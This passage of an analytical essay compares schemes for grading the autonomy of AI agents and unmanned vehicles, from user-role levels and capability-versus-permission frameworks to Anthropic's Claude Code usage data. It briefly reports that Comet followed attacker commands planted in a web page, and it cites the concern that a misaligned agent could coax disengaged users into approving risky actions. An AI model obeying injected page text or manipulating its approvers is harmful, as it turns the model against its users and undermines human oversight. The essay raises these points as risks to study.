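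Another difference is that the ALFUS axis measures human involvement, whereas Feng and colleagues allow the user to be a program. The medical agent could be at level 1 because it acts only when the chatbot calls on it, even if no human supervises either. Anyone who takes a low level as evidence of human oversight would also need to know whether the user is a person.

### Two other single scales

Autonomy levels could help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposed a scale for this purpose. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief based on that paper, develops the idea by analogy with British law on self-driving cars.

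Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Responsibility passes to an authorised entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, but the person must still make sure that the car is insured and that passengers wear seat belts. A 2018 Act covers civil claims. The insurer pays the injured person promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

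Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, with liability falling mainly on users at levels 1 to 3 and shifting towards developers at levels 4 and 5 (in the brief's summary, the shift begins at level 3). The levels combine the breadth of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and its access to tools and the outside world. The calculator agent is hard to place on such a scale because its narrow task suggests a low level but its lack of supervision suggests a high one.

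Interface warns against applying the rule mechanically. If less control always meant less liability, people might deploy level 5 agents carelessly, believing that somebody else would pay. Interface would therefore keep some duty of care on users, especially when they choose an agent. It also notes that self-driving cars need official authorisation in Britain, while AI agents do not. It adds that such cars were not yet in use on British roads in April 2025, so there was little evidence that the law worked.

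Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade an agent by how much its model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, chooses a tool and its inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

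Mitchell and colleagues examined research, product marketing and industry surveys to identify the benefits and risks of agents for fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people increase as users cede control, and they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their clearest example is security. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create vulnerabilities that nobody foresaw. This is a reasonable argument for treating the top level differently, but it is based on mechanisms and examples, not on a comparison of how often agents at different levels cause harm.

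Mitchell and colleagues call for widespread adoption of clear levels, but their scale can give almost the opposite result from the scale of user roles. A coding agent that asks permission before each command still writes and runs new code, so it ranks at the top of their scale but near the bottom of the user-role scale. The unsupervised calculator agent ranks low on their scale and high on the user-role scale. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a permission requirement keeps the coding agent out of their top level, because elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". In that case, an evaluator needs to know the user's role as well as the code.

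### The levels applied to thirty products

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, tested the user-role levels on a larger scale. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 products that were publicly available by the end of 2025, could be used without programming expertise and could do general-purpose tasks. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and thirteen were business platforms on which customers build their own agents.

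To count as an agent, a product also had to reach at least level 2 on the user-role scale, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change its environment, and adapt to new tasks. Staufer and colleagues graded only autonomy by level, but they needed separate tests of goals, environment and generality to decide which products to grade.

Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test how the agents behaved. Each annotator filled in a category of fields, such as autonomy and control, across products, which should have made the grades more consistent. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. That number covers all the fields, including easy ones such as the developer's name, so it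 is a poor measure of how often two people would assign the same autonomy level. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but they made substantive comments on only four products.

The trial was also only partly independent, because Kevin Feng, the levels' first author, co-authored the Index and was one of its annotators.

| Product or group | Levels assigned |
|---|---|
| Chat-first assistants | 1 to 3 |
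| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 1 to 4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 |
| Browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a customer designs an agent | 1 to 2 |
| Agents running on those platforms | Often 3 to 5 |

The levels brought out a useful contrast. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, once given a request, proceeds without such approvals. But Comet's level does not reflect a fact about its surroundings that matters at least as much. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. The Index records this vulnerability in a different field.

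Most products received a range of levels instead of a single one. Claude Code covers four of the five levels because its user can keep it in a planning mode, where it behaves much like a chatbot, or turn on automatic approval and let it take many steps alone. So although Feng and colleagues assign the choice of level to developers, the user can sometimes change it in the middle of a job. Even the ranges don't always fit. Staufer and colleagues put chat-first assistants at levels 1 to 3 but put "deep research", a mode within the same kind of product, at levels 3 to 5.

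It is harder to tell who the user is on the business platforms. An employee designs an agent with some help from the software, and the agent later starts by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. If the user is whoever makes the initial request, it isn't obvious who the user is when a database entry starts the work. Staufer and colleagues handle this by grading the design stage and the running agent separately. They give HubSpot's Breeze agents levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when the agents run automatically.

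Some products may not meet the conditions for the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at level 5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the products, including Breeze, even though they can run autonomously. These products may have undocumented switches, which annotators who rely on public documents cannot detect.

### Approvals that nobody reads

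The main objection to grading by role is that a user can hold a role without performing it. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything provides almost no oversight, but the agent stays at level 4 because its design hasn't changed.

Suppose an agent asks for forty approvals during a two-hour job. If the user spends 45 seconds on each, the interaction takes thirty minutes, or 25% of the job, which falls in levels 7 to 9 on the ALFUS reference scale. If they spend three seconds on each, it takes two minutes, less than 2% of the job, and the ALFUS level approaches 10. The user's role is the same in both cases. Measuring interaction time would at least reveal the difference, though it is not a complete remedy, since a user can also look at a request for 45 seconds without understanding it.

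Feng and colleagues list this problem among the open questions for level 4. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. Their design partly addresses these concerns. A level 4 agent asks only about consequential actions, which should limit the number of requests, and they recommend the level for work in which a wrong decision does little damage. For higher-stakes work, a developer can choose level 3, where the agent must ask for real feedback as well as simple approvals. But the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues leave that question open too.

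They also concede that agents at different levels may pose similar risks. In their example, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent can't, but the risks are similar if a user can enable the level 4 agent to do so with one simple approval.

A lower level doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An agent that needs permission before every action generates more requests than one that asks only about payments, so its user has more reason to stop reading them. Legal levels could add to the requests, since Interface expects them to encourage developers to build in control points, such as approvals for financial transactions. If courts treated every approval as evidence that the user was in control, a developer could reduce its liability by adding prompts that users click through. Interface's answer is that developers should provide safeguards for cases where human oversight falls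 short.

Claude Code already has one such safeguard. Staufer and colleagues report that the user can confine its commands to a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to files and the network, so that the agent needs to ask for permission less often. This raises the agent's grade on a scale of user roles, because the user does less. The sandbox makes fewer approvals acceptable, but it is part of the environment, so a grade based only on the user's role would leave it out.

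## The case for two scales, capability and permission

A company can be confident that an agent could do a job alone and still have someone check its work. A grade based on the user's role reflects that someone checks the work, but not whether the agent needs to be checked. Some researchers therefore use separate scales for what a system can do and how much independence people give it.

### Levels of AGI

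In "Levels of AGI" (2023), also titled *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a common way to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. One is to grade a system's potential instead of its deployment. A system that can do the required tasks qualifies even if nobody uses it for them, since legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use.

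Their capability grid has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The examples below are their ratings from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
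|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
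| 5, superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system's level depends on the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. They rated the models "emerging AGI" overall.

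The grid is hard to apply precisely. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass, and they propose no benchmark because they want a wider range of people to help design one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the grid needs a fuller account of how human percentiles translate into levels, and a settled procedure for revising them. The grid also has only two columns for generality, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it into six levels. An agent that only writes code, answers email and edits spreadsheets falls somewhere between the two columns.

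Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, by how a person and an AI system work together. For each autonomy level, they estimate which capability levels would make successful use possible or likely.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Human does everything | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1, tool | Human controls the task; AI does routine parts | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI |
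| 2, consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3, collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, expert | AI leads; human gives guidance or does subtasks | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5, agent | AI is fully autonomous | None given | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

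These names describe the AI's role, so a "consultant" here is an AI system that waits for a human to call on it. In the scale from Feng and colleagues, a consultant is a user whom the agent consults.

Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. When fully self-driving cars are widely available, for example, people may still want to drive manually for fun, to teach a learner, to take a driving test, or because extreme weather has made the sensors unreliable. A company could also give one AI system different levels of autonomy for different jobs.

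A high capability rating may also overstate what people get from a system in practice. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better than most people. But they thought it might be only competent in ordinary use, because most people struggled to write prompts that brought out its best work. A company deciding how much freedom to give an agent would need to rate how well the agent performs when the company's own staff use it.

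The two scales overlap at the top. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI system at autonomy level 5 acts in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them, so an unsupervised agent that behaves badly has no obvious level. In 2023, Morris and colleagues described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but Staufer and colleagues found products that could run at the top of the user-role scale by the end of 2025. These claims are compatible because Staufer and colleagues graded how the products were designed to run, while Morris and colleagues were predicting when people could use such systems successfully.

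### The ExxonMobil framework

Morris and colleagues leave designers and users to choose the autonomy level but give no procedure for choosing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for large companies. All six authors work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which had spent two years reviewing its AI projects with a risk questionnaire and trained advisers. That process worked well for earlier kinds of AI, but it did not define an agent or include a way to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

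Zheng and colleagues compare agents with employees, who may be fully able to do a job but still need approval first. They argue that scales modelled on the SAE driving levels often merge ability with permission. The SAE standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, bases its levels on the role that the design assigns to each participant. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under that standard. The driving levels therefore resemble the user-role scale more than a test of ability or a grant of permission.

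The framework has five capability levels, C1 to C5, and five levels of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C) | Comparable worker | Allowed autonomy (A) | Scope of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives or does simple reasoning when called | Tool | Does a limited task when a person calls on it | One local task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Adviser | Gives recommendations; people take every action | Decision support |
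| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Junior operator | Carries out several steps under supervision | A workflow |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Senior operator | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody approves each step | A system |
| 5 | Also monitors and adapts, and can run whole operations | Plant manager | Makes and carries out decisions within policies set beforehand | An organisation |

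The capability levels depend on how much of the work an agent can organise for itself. A C3 agent can follow an instruction to analyse a particular dataset. A C4 agent can start from a request for a market report, find the data, analyse it, write the text and revise it.

The decision has four steps:

1. Reviewers rate the system's capability from what it can observably do, such as reasoning, planning and using tools.
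2. The rating sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy, from A1 for a C1 system to A5 for a C5 system.
3. Reviewers decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it is too high, they can choose a lower level.
4. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the system in its current form.

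The second step amounts to a simple rule:

*allowed autonomy level ≤ capability level*

The rule permits fifteen of the twenty-five possible pairs of levels and excludes the ten in which a system's permitted autonomy would be higher than its capability. Within that limit, the permitted level depends mostly on the third step, for which ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues advise other companies to use their own risk process or create one, so two companies could agree on an agent's capability and still permit different levels of autonomy.

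The permission scale also depends on the task. At A3, an agent needs approval for an action unless people can reverse it or have some way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues consider a change to a source-code repository reversible, because programmers can restore the earlier version, but they consider a command sent to an industrial chemical process irreversible. The same agent with the same supervisor could therefore meet the conditions for A3 in one job but not in the other.

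The first two levels are in an odd order. An A1 agent carries out a limited task when called on, while an A2 agent only gives advice. A program that sends an email when a user clicks a button therefore seems to belong at A1, and one that only recommends sending it at A2. The A2 program may deal with a larger question, but it has less power to act.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

The company's first example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervising agent receives a request in ordinary language and passes parts of it to specialised agents. If someone asks it to fix missing data, one agent locates the gaps, another reads the logs to find the cause, and the system starts a repair job. The developers limit each specialised agent to chains of about three or four reasoning steps because language models become less reliable over longer ones.

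Each specialised agent rates C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it can divide a goal into parts and coordinate the work. It doesn't reach C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor and adapt itself. A reviewer who rated only the individual agents would have set the ceiling at A3 instead of A4.

ExxonMobil runs the system at A3, partly because an unsupervised backfill job, which fills in missing records, could corrupt the data that later processes use, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing power. A human supervisor therefore approves consequential actions and can intervene. The company also limits how many times the agents can repeat a loop, keeps a permanent record of their actions, and passes the user's identity to each tool.

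Zheng and colleagues justify allowing A3 partly because the company can check repairs against reliable data and reverse them. But people can only reverse an error they have found. If a faulty repair goes unnoticed for a week, other programs may have used the corrupted records by then. Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 workable, in which the agents recommend repairs and people carry them out. As its safeguards change, the company could move between A2 and A3 without rating the system's capability again.

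The second system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. The engineers have to review about 20,000 field reports a year, including free-text notes, inspection records and equipment drawings. A supervising agent sends each question to a specialist that can, for example, search the company's databases, interpret a drawing or calculate what size a piece of equipment should be. Zheng and colleagues rate this system C3 because its supervisor follows an established workflow and doesn't build a plan for an open-ended goal.

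The advisory system runs at A2, so engineers make every consequential decision and take every action themselves. Fixed checks constrain the agents' reasoning, but the company has no independent source of correct answers to check their conclusions against. A correct interpretation often requires an engineer's judgement. Most physical actions are also irreversible, and Zheng and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

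Keeping people in charge is sensible, but engineers can accept advice without checking it, just as users can approve requests without reading them. If the engineers work 250 days a year, 20,000 reports comes to 80 a day for the whole staff, and they may be tempted to accept the system's summaries without opening the reports.

ExxonMobil assigned both capability ratings itself. Zheng and colleagues report no independent check, no comparison between reviewers, and no figures for errors or accidents at different autonomy levels. In both cases the permitted level is one below the capability rating, so subtracting one from every rating would give the same results. Zheng and colleagues say a lower level is not always necessary, but they give no example of a system that runs at its capability rating. The cases show how a company can explain a restriction, but they provide little evidence about whether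 another company would choose the same one.

### Whether capability should limit autonomy

On the ExxonMobil scales, a system's capability rating limits how much freedom it can be given, though even a highly capable system may be given very little. Morris and colleagues set a softer limit by estimating when each autonomy level becomes possible or likely. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that a fairly weak agent can act autonomously on a simple, well-defined task.

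The dispute is partly about how to define autonomy. Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. On that definition, capability limits autonomy, because an agent that can't manage alone isn't autonomous. On the design-based definition from Feng and colleagues, an incompetent agent can be highly autonomous. Whichever definition a company prefers, it still has to decide whether to leave a weak agent unattended.

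A camera system could spend all night finding cracked bottles and pushing them off a conveyor belt. Recognising cracks is a C1 ability, so the ExxonMobil table would limit the system to A1, where a person has to call on it for each task. But if it recognises cracks reliably, there is little reason to make someone press a button for every bottle. Zheng and colleagues themselves list isolated manufacturing systems as an example of C1, and some of those presumably run for hours without anyone calling on them.

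Zheng and colleagues' text can be read as more permissive than their table. They write that a less capable system may have greater freedom "within a tightly constrained scope". This could mean only that a C3 system at A3 has more freedom than a C4 system at A2, which their rule allows. In that case, a narrow scope can make the risk acceptable but can't raise the limit set by the system's capability rating, and the bottle sorter remains at A1. If the sentence means that a narrow scope can justify exceeding that limit, it contradicts the table.

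The ceiling seems reasonable largely because higher permission levels also cover a wider scope of work. An A5 agent works across an organisation, so it needs the ability to run complex operations, however closely people supervise it. The scale has no level for the bottle sorter, which does a local task, as at A1, with nobody supervising each step, as at A5.

The self-driving car raises a similar problem for Morris and colleagues. They expect full autonomy to become likely only with exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but they also write that a fully self-driving car would probably be a narrow AI at level 4 or 5. Such a car would need no driver, even if it could only drive. They partly allow for this elsewhere, noting that a general system with uneven abilities may be ready for more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

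A separate score for the task would remove the conflict. Reviewers could compare an agent's capability with what a particular job requires, instead of giving the agent one ceiling for every job:

*ready to work alone on a job if available capability ≥ required capability*

The scores below are invented to show the difference. The mail and payroll jobs use the same agent.

| Job | Available capability | Required capability | Ceiling under the ExxonMobil rule | Ready to work alone? |
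|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cracked bottles | 1 | 1 | A1 | Yes |
| Sorting company mail | 4 | 2 | A4 | Yes |
| Rewriting a payroll system | 4 | 5 | A4 | No |

The ceiling is too low for the bottle sorter and too high for the payroll job, because nobody approves individual steps at A4. The reviewers would have to notice the payroll problem when they considered the risk. With a task score, Feng and colleagues can be right about the bottle sorter, and Zheng and colleagues can still be right that an agent shouldn't work alone on a job beyond its abilities. ALFUS makes the same comparison in its risk postulate.

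An agent that passed this test might still need supervision. For example, it could be fully able to transfer money but need approval to do so because a single mistake would be expensive. The company would therefore need a permission scale as well, but the agent's capability at each job would limit how much permission it could have for that job.

Caution with weak agents is still reasonable, because they may not detect when a simple job has become harder. If the factory switched to patterned glass, the sorter might mistake the pattern for cracks and throw away a night's production. Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy may work well only if a system can recognize when it should ask a human for help. The factory could reduce the danger by using one kind of glass and stopping the belt if the rejection rate rises sharply. Both precautions control the sorter's environment,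 so the required capability has to be defined for a task in particular surroundings.

### The Army's non-contextual scale

Researchers connected with the US Army had earlier tried to rate unmanned vehicles without describing their missions or environments. In *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011) objected that existing methods required extensive field testing and gave a rating for only one mission and environment. They proposed testing the parts of an unmanned ground vehicle instead, and called the result its non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP). Their 2013 paper, *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, applied the approach to unmanned systems in general.

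Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, explain how the levels work for small drones. NCAP divides a drone's operation into perception, modelling, planning and execution, and the level depends on how many of these the drone performs for itself:

- At level 0, it has sensors but doesn't use them to build a model of its surroundings. A remotely piloted drone with several cameras belongs here.
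- At level 1, it builds a model, for example by detecting an object in its camera images, but still needs a pilot.
- At level 2, it uses the model to plan possible routes, but a person chooses the best one.
- At level 3, it carries out its plan without human help.

The ExxonMobil capability levels progress similarly, from perception through reasoning to planning and action, although Zheng and colleagues don't cite the Army work. NCAP rates what a machine could do and has no counterpart to ExxonMobil's permission levels.

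Hertel and colleagues assigned autonomy levels to seven drones from their specifications and abilities. Three were at level 3, one at level 1 and three at level 0. They also scored the drones' components, using features such as flight time, speed and camera resolution, because a drone can be well equipped without being autonomous. One level 0 drone could fly for 50 minutes, while one level 3 drone could fly for only 15. The original method added the component score to the autonomy level, but Hertel and colleagues objected that these were very different measures and plotted them on separate axes.

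Such a rating is much cheaper than testing every mission, and it can help a buyer narrow down a list of drones. But level 3 still depends on the mission, because it requires a drone to need no human input "during its mission". A drone that crosses an open field by itself may need a pilot in a collapsed tunnel, and a buyer can't tell from its specifications alone whether it will.

NCAP's autonomy level also doesn't depend on whether the machine succeeds. According to *Autonomy levels*, a page in roboticlab.eu's online robotics course, a machine that fails its whole mission without human help gets the same level as one that completes the mission without help. The main drawback, according to the course, is that users can't tell from the level which of several machines is best for a particular mission.

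Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) later proposed a measure that took the mission into account again. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* introduced Mission Performance Potential, which predicts how well a machine could perform a given set of missions at a given level of autonomy. The team calculated it for a drone tracking a target and compared the prediction with field tests. According to roboticlab.eu, the measure allows for the same machine to do well on one mission and badly on another, and for its performance to fall when it is given more autonomy. A user could therefore consider whether a drone that can fly alone would track its target better with more help from an operator.

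## The case against giving a system any fixed level

A drone may fly to its search area by itself, follow a pilot's commands during the search, and then land by itself. An evaluator who gives the whole flight one autonomy level has to use the level of one phase or average all three. Some researchers conclude that autonomy levels apply to particular phases of work and not to the drone itself.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

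The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force on autonomy reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had funded. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force judged these studies "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and advised the department to stop using levels.

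Its main argument was that a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time. People may need to control some of them closely while a computer handles the rest, so a system can be at several levels at once. The division of work also changes during a mission, as new targets appear or the weather gets worse.

The Defense Science Board's task force thought much of the trouble came from a misreading of Sheridan. He had meant his levels as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The armed services used them as roadmaps, as if a vehicle operated at one level and engineers should work their way up the scale. According to the task force, this led programmers to concentrate on the functions a level required and neglect the displays and tools that let operators check what a system was doing. Extra staff then had to make up for the missing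 displays and tools.

The task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. One of its examples is a drone operation that often needed 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. But the task force attributes this to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 patrols to 85 running around the clock. The example shows what happens when commanders push a system past its designed capacity, but it doesn't show whether levels contributed.

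In place of levels, the task force proposed examining each design from three views:

- The cognitive echelon view covers whose work the automation supports, from the operator who controls one vehicle, through the team leader who plans its mission, to the commander who allocates many vehicles.
- The timeline view covers how the division of work changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission.
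- The trade-space view covers what a design gives up in exchange for more automation. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise.

A description of the search drone might then look like this (the entries are invented):

| Function | Start of mission | Main part | End of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Computer takes off | Computer flies to the area; pilot flies the search | Computer lands |
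| Planning | Team leader approves a computed route | Team leader replans when the computer reports a problem | Computer plans the route home |
| Interpreting images | Nobody | Sensor operator | Computer sorts the images; analyst reviews them |

The table shows a designer that the pilot has to be ready at the start of the search but could do something else during the landing. It contains no score, so a buyer can't use it to rank two drones. The task force called the framework a starting point and wrote it for people who design and review systems. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the leader of the department's autonomy research community, repeated the recommendation on an opening slide.

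### Independence as a relation

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extends the task force's case. It separates two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle encourages people to over-trust it, while giving it too little leaves its abilities under-used. The early Mars rovers were under-used in this way because a failure would have been so expensive that NASA managed them closely through a large team of engineers.

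This is close to the distinction between capability and permission, but Bradshaw and colleagues add that self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. A home thermostat needs no help in a house, yet it isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. They therefore describe autonomy as an idealised account of how a machine, its work and its situation interact. On this view, a thermostat's level can't be given without specifying the situation it works in.

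Critics of fixed levels also doubt that the levels form a proper order. Suppose one research agent chooses its own search terms but asks before it saves anything, while another follows a fixed list of searches and saves the results without asking. The first makes more of the decisions about the research, but the second needs less approval, so it isn't clear which should have the higher level.

Another of their objections is that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A household robot may clean a room by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. A scale that treats human involvement as just the part of the task the machine doesn't do can miss this new work.

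Several of these objections apply mainly to a scale with one axis. ALFUS already records the mission and the environment, so it can distinguish a thermostat in a house from one in Antarctica. But separate axes don't solve the problem of change over time, because all the scores can change during a job. Bradshaw and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research on automation, without testing whether designers do better when they abandon levels. Their agreement with the task force isn't independent support, because they quote its report at length and the report cites work by Bradshaw's co-author David Woods.

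### Nominal and instantaneous levels

In 2007, the ALFUS working group left open how to account for change and did not choose between two senses of a level. A nominal level describes a system or a task in general, while an instantaneous level describes it at one moment. Huang and colleagues note that people typically use ALFUS levels in the nominal sense.

The choice can matter a good deal even for a simple measure such as interaction time. Take the two-hour road survey with thirty minutes of operator interaction, which falls in the ALFUS band for levels 7 to 9. Here are two ways to spend those thirty minutes:

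- The operator drives the vehicle by remote control through a village for half an hour, and the vehicle drives itself for the other ninety minutes.
- The vehicle needs fifteen seconds of help in every minute, for all two hours.

The operator in the village survey could do something else for ninety minutes, while the other operator can never leave. The village survey is at level 0 for half an hour and near level 10 for the rest. It spends no time at levels 7 to 9, so it is never at its nominal level.

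Huang and colleagues mention that one way to keep more of this information is to attach a measure of uncertainty or other statistics to a level, but they don't develop the idea. To add these statistics, an evaluator would need records of how a system's independence varies in use. Some such records now exist for AI agents.

### How people use Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" but something that arises from how the model behaves, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. The paper draws on Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

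A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The longest turns in the same product were thus at least sixty times as long as a typical one.

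The figure rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. It then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the number of users had doubled by mid-February, bringing in a wider mix of people, and that many users had gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, the agent's measured independence fell because its users and their tasks had changed.

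Experience also changes how people use the tool. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But users also interrupted the agent more often over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users therefore seem to give the agent more independence when measured by approvals, but less when measured by interruptions.

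Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

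The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons it stopped, as Claude classified them.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
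| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Feng and colleagues would class a user who chooses between approaches as a consultant (level 3) and a user who supplies a password or an approval as an approver (level 4). A user of Claude Code may do both in one session. Anthropic also warns that its figures don't rule out the agent stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

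The sample of tool calls covers a wider range of work. Claude scored each call for autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9, while sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Some of the actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

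### The limits of the usage data

All of these figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own products. Nearly half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the results before relying on them. Engineers may therefore be more willing to leave an agent alone than lawyers or doctors would be. The data end in early 2026, and Anthropic expects the patterns to change.

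Claude did much of the classification, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In their checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the percentages for human involvement are upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The company also has an interest in the conclusions. It recommends that regulators not require a human to approve every action, and such a requirement would presumably make its own agent slower to use. Its data are relevant to whether approval should be required but can't settle the question, because users may interrupt more often without catching more of the serious mistakes.

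Turn length doesn't measure the user's attention either. A 45-minute turn counts as 45 minutes whether the user watches all of it or goes to lunch, so nobody could calculate the ALFUS ratio of interaction time from these figures.

These limits weaken any claim about how independent AI agents are on average. They matter less for the claim that independence varies within one product, because the turn lengths were timed directly and vary so widely.

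### What a level on the box would mean

In a later study, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, enough time to use it in different ways. A programmer might plan a change with it in the morning, approve its commands one at a time after lunch, and turn on automatic approval for routine tests later in the afternoon. Staufer and colleagues put the product at levels 1 to 4 on the user-role scale, and this programmer could cover most of that range in a day.

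A manufacturer who had to print a single number could choose the highest level that the product allows. "Level 4" would then be a warning about what a user can turn on, like the top speed in a car's specifications, but it would be little guide to how independently the agent was working at any given time. Printing the most common level instead would understate how independently the agent can work. If half of all turns end within 45 seconds, the label might lead a manager to assume close supervision and overlook the rare turns that last most of an hour.

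Turns that are rare overall can still happen every day in a large organisation. If a company's staff started 10,000 turns a day and the January figures applied to them, about ten of those turns would run for more than 45 minutes.

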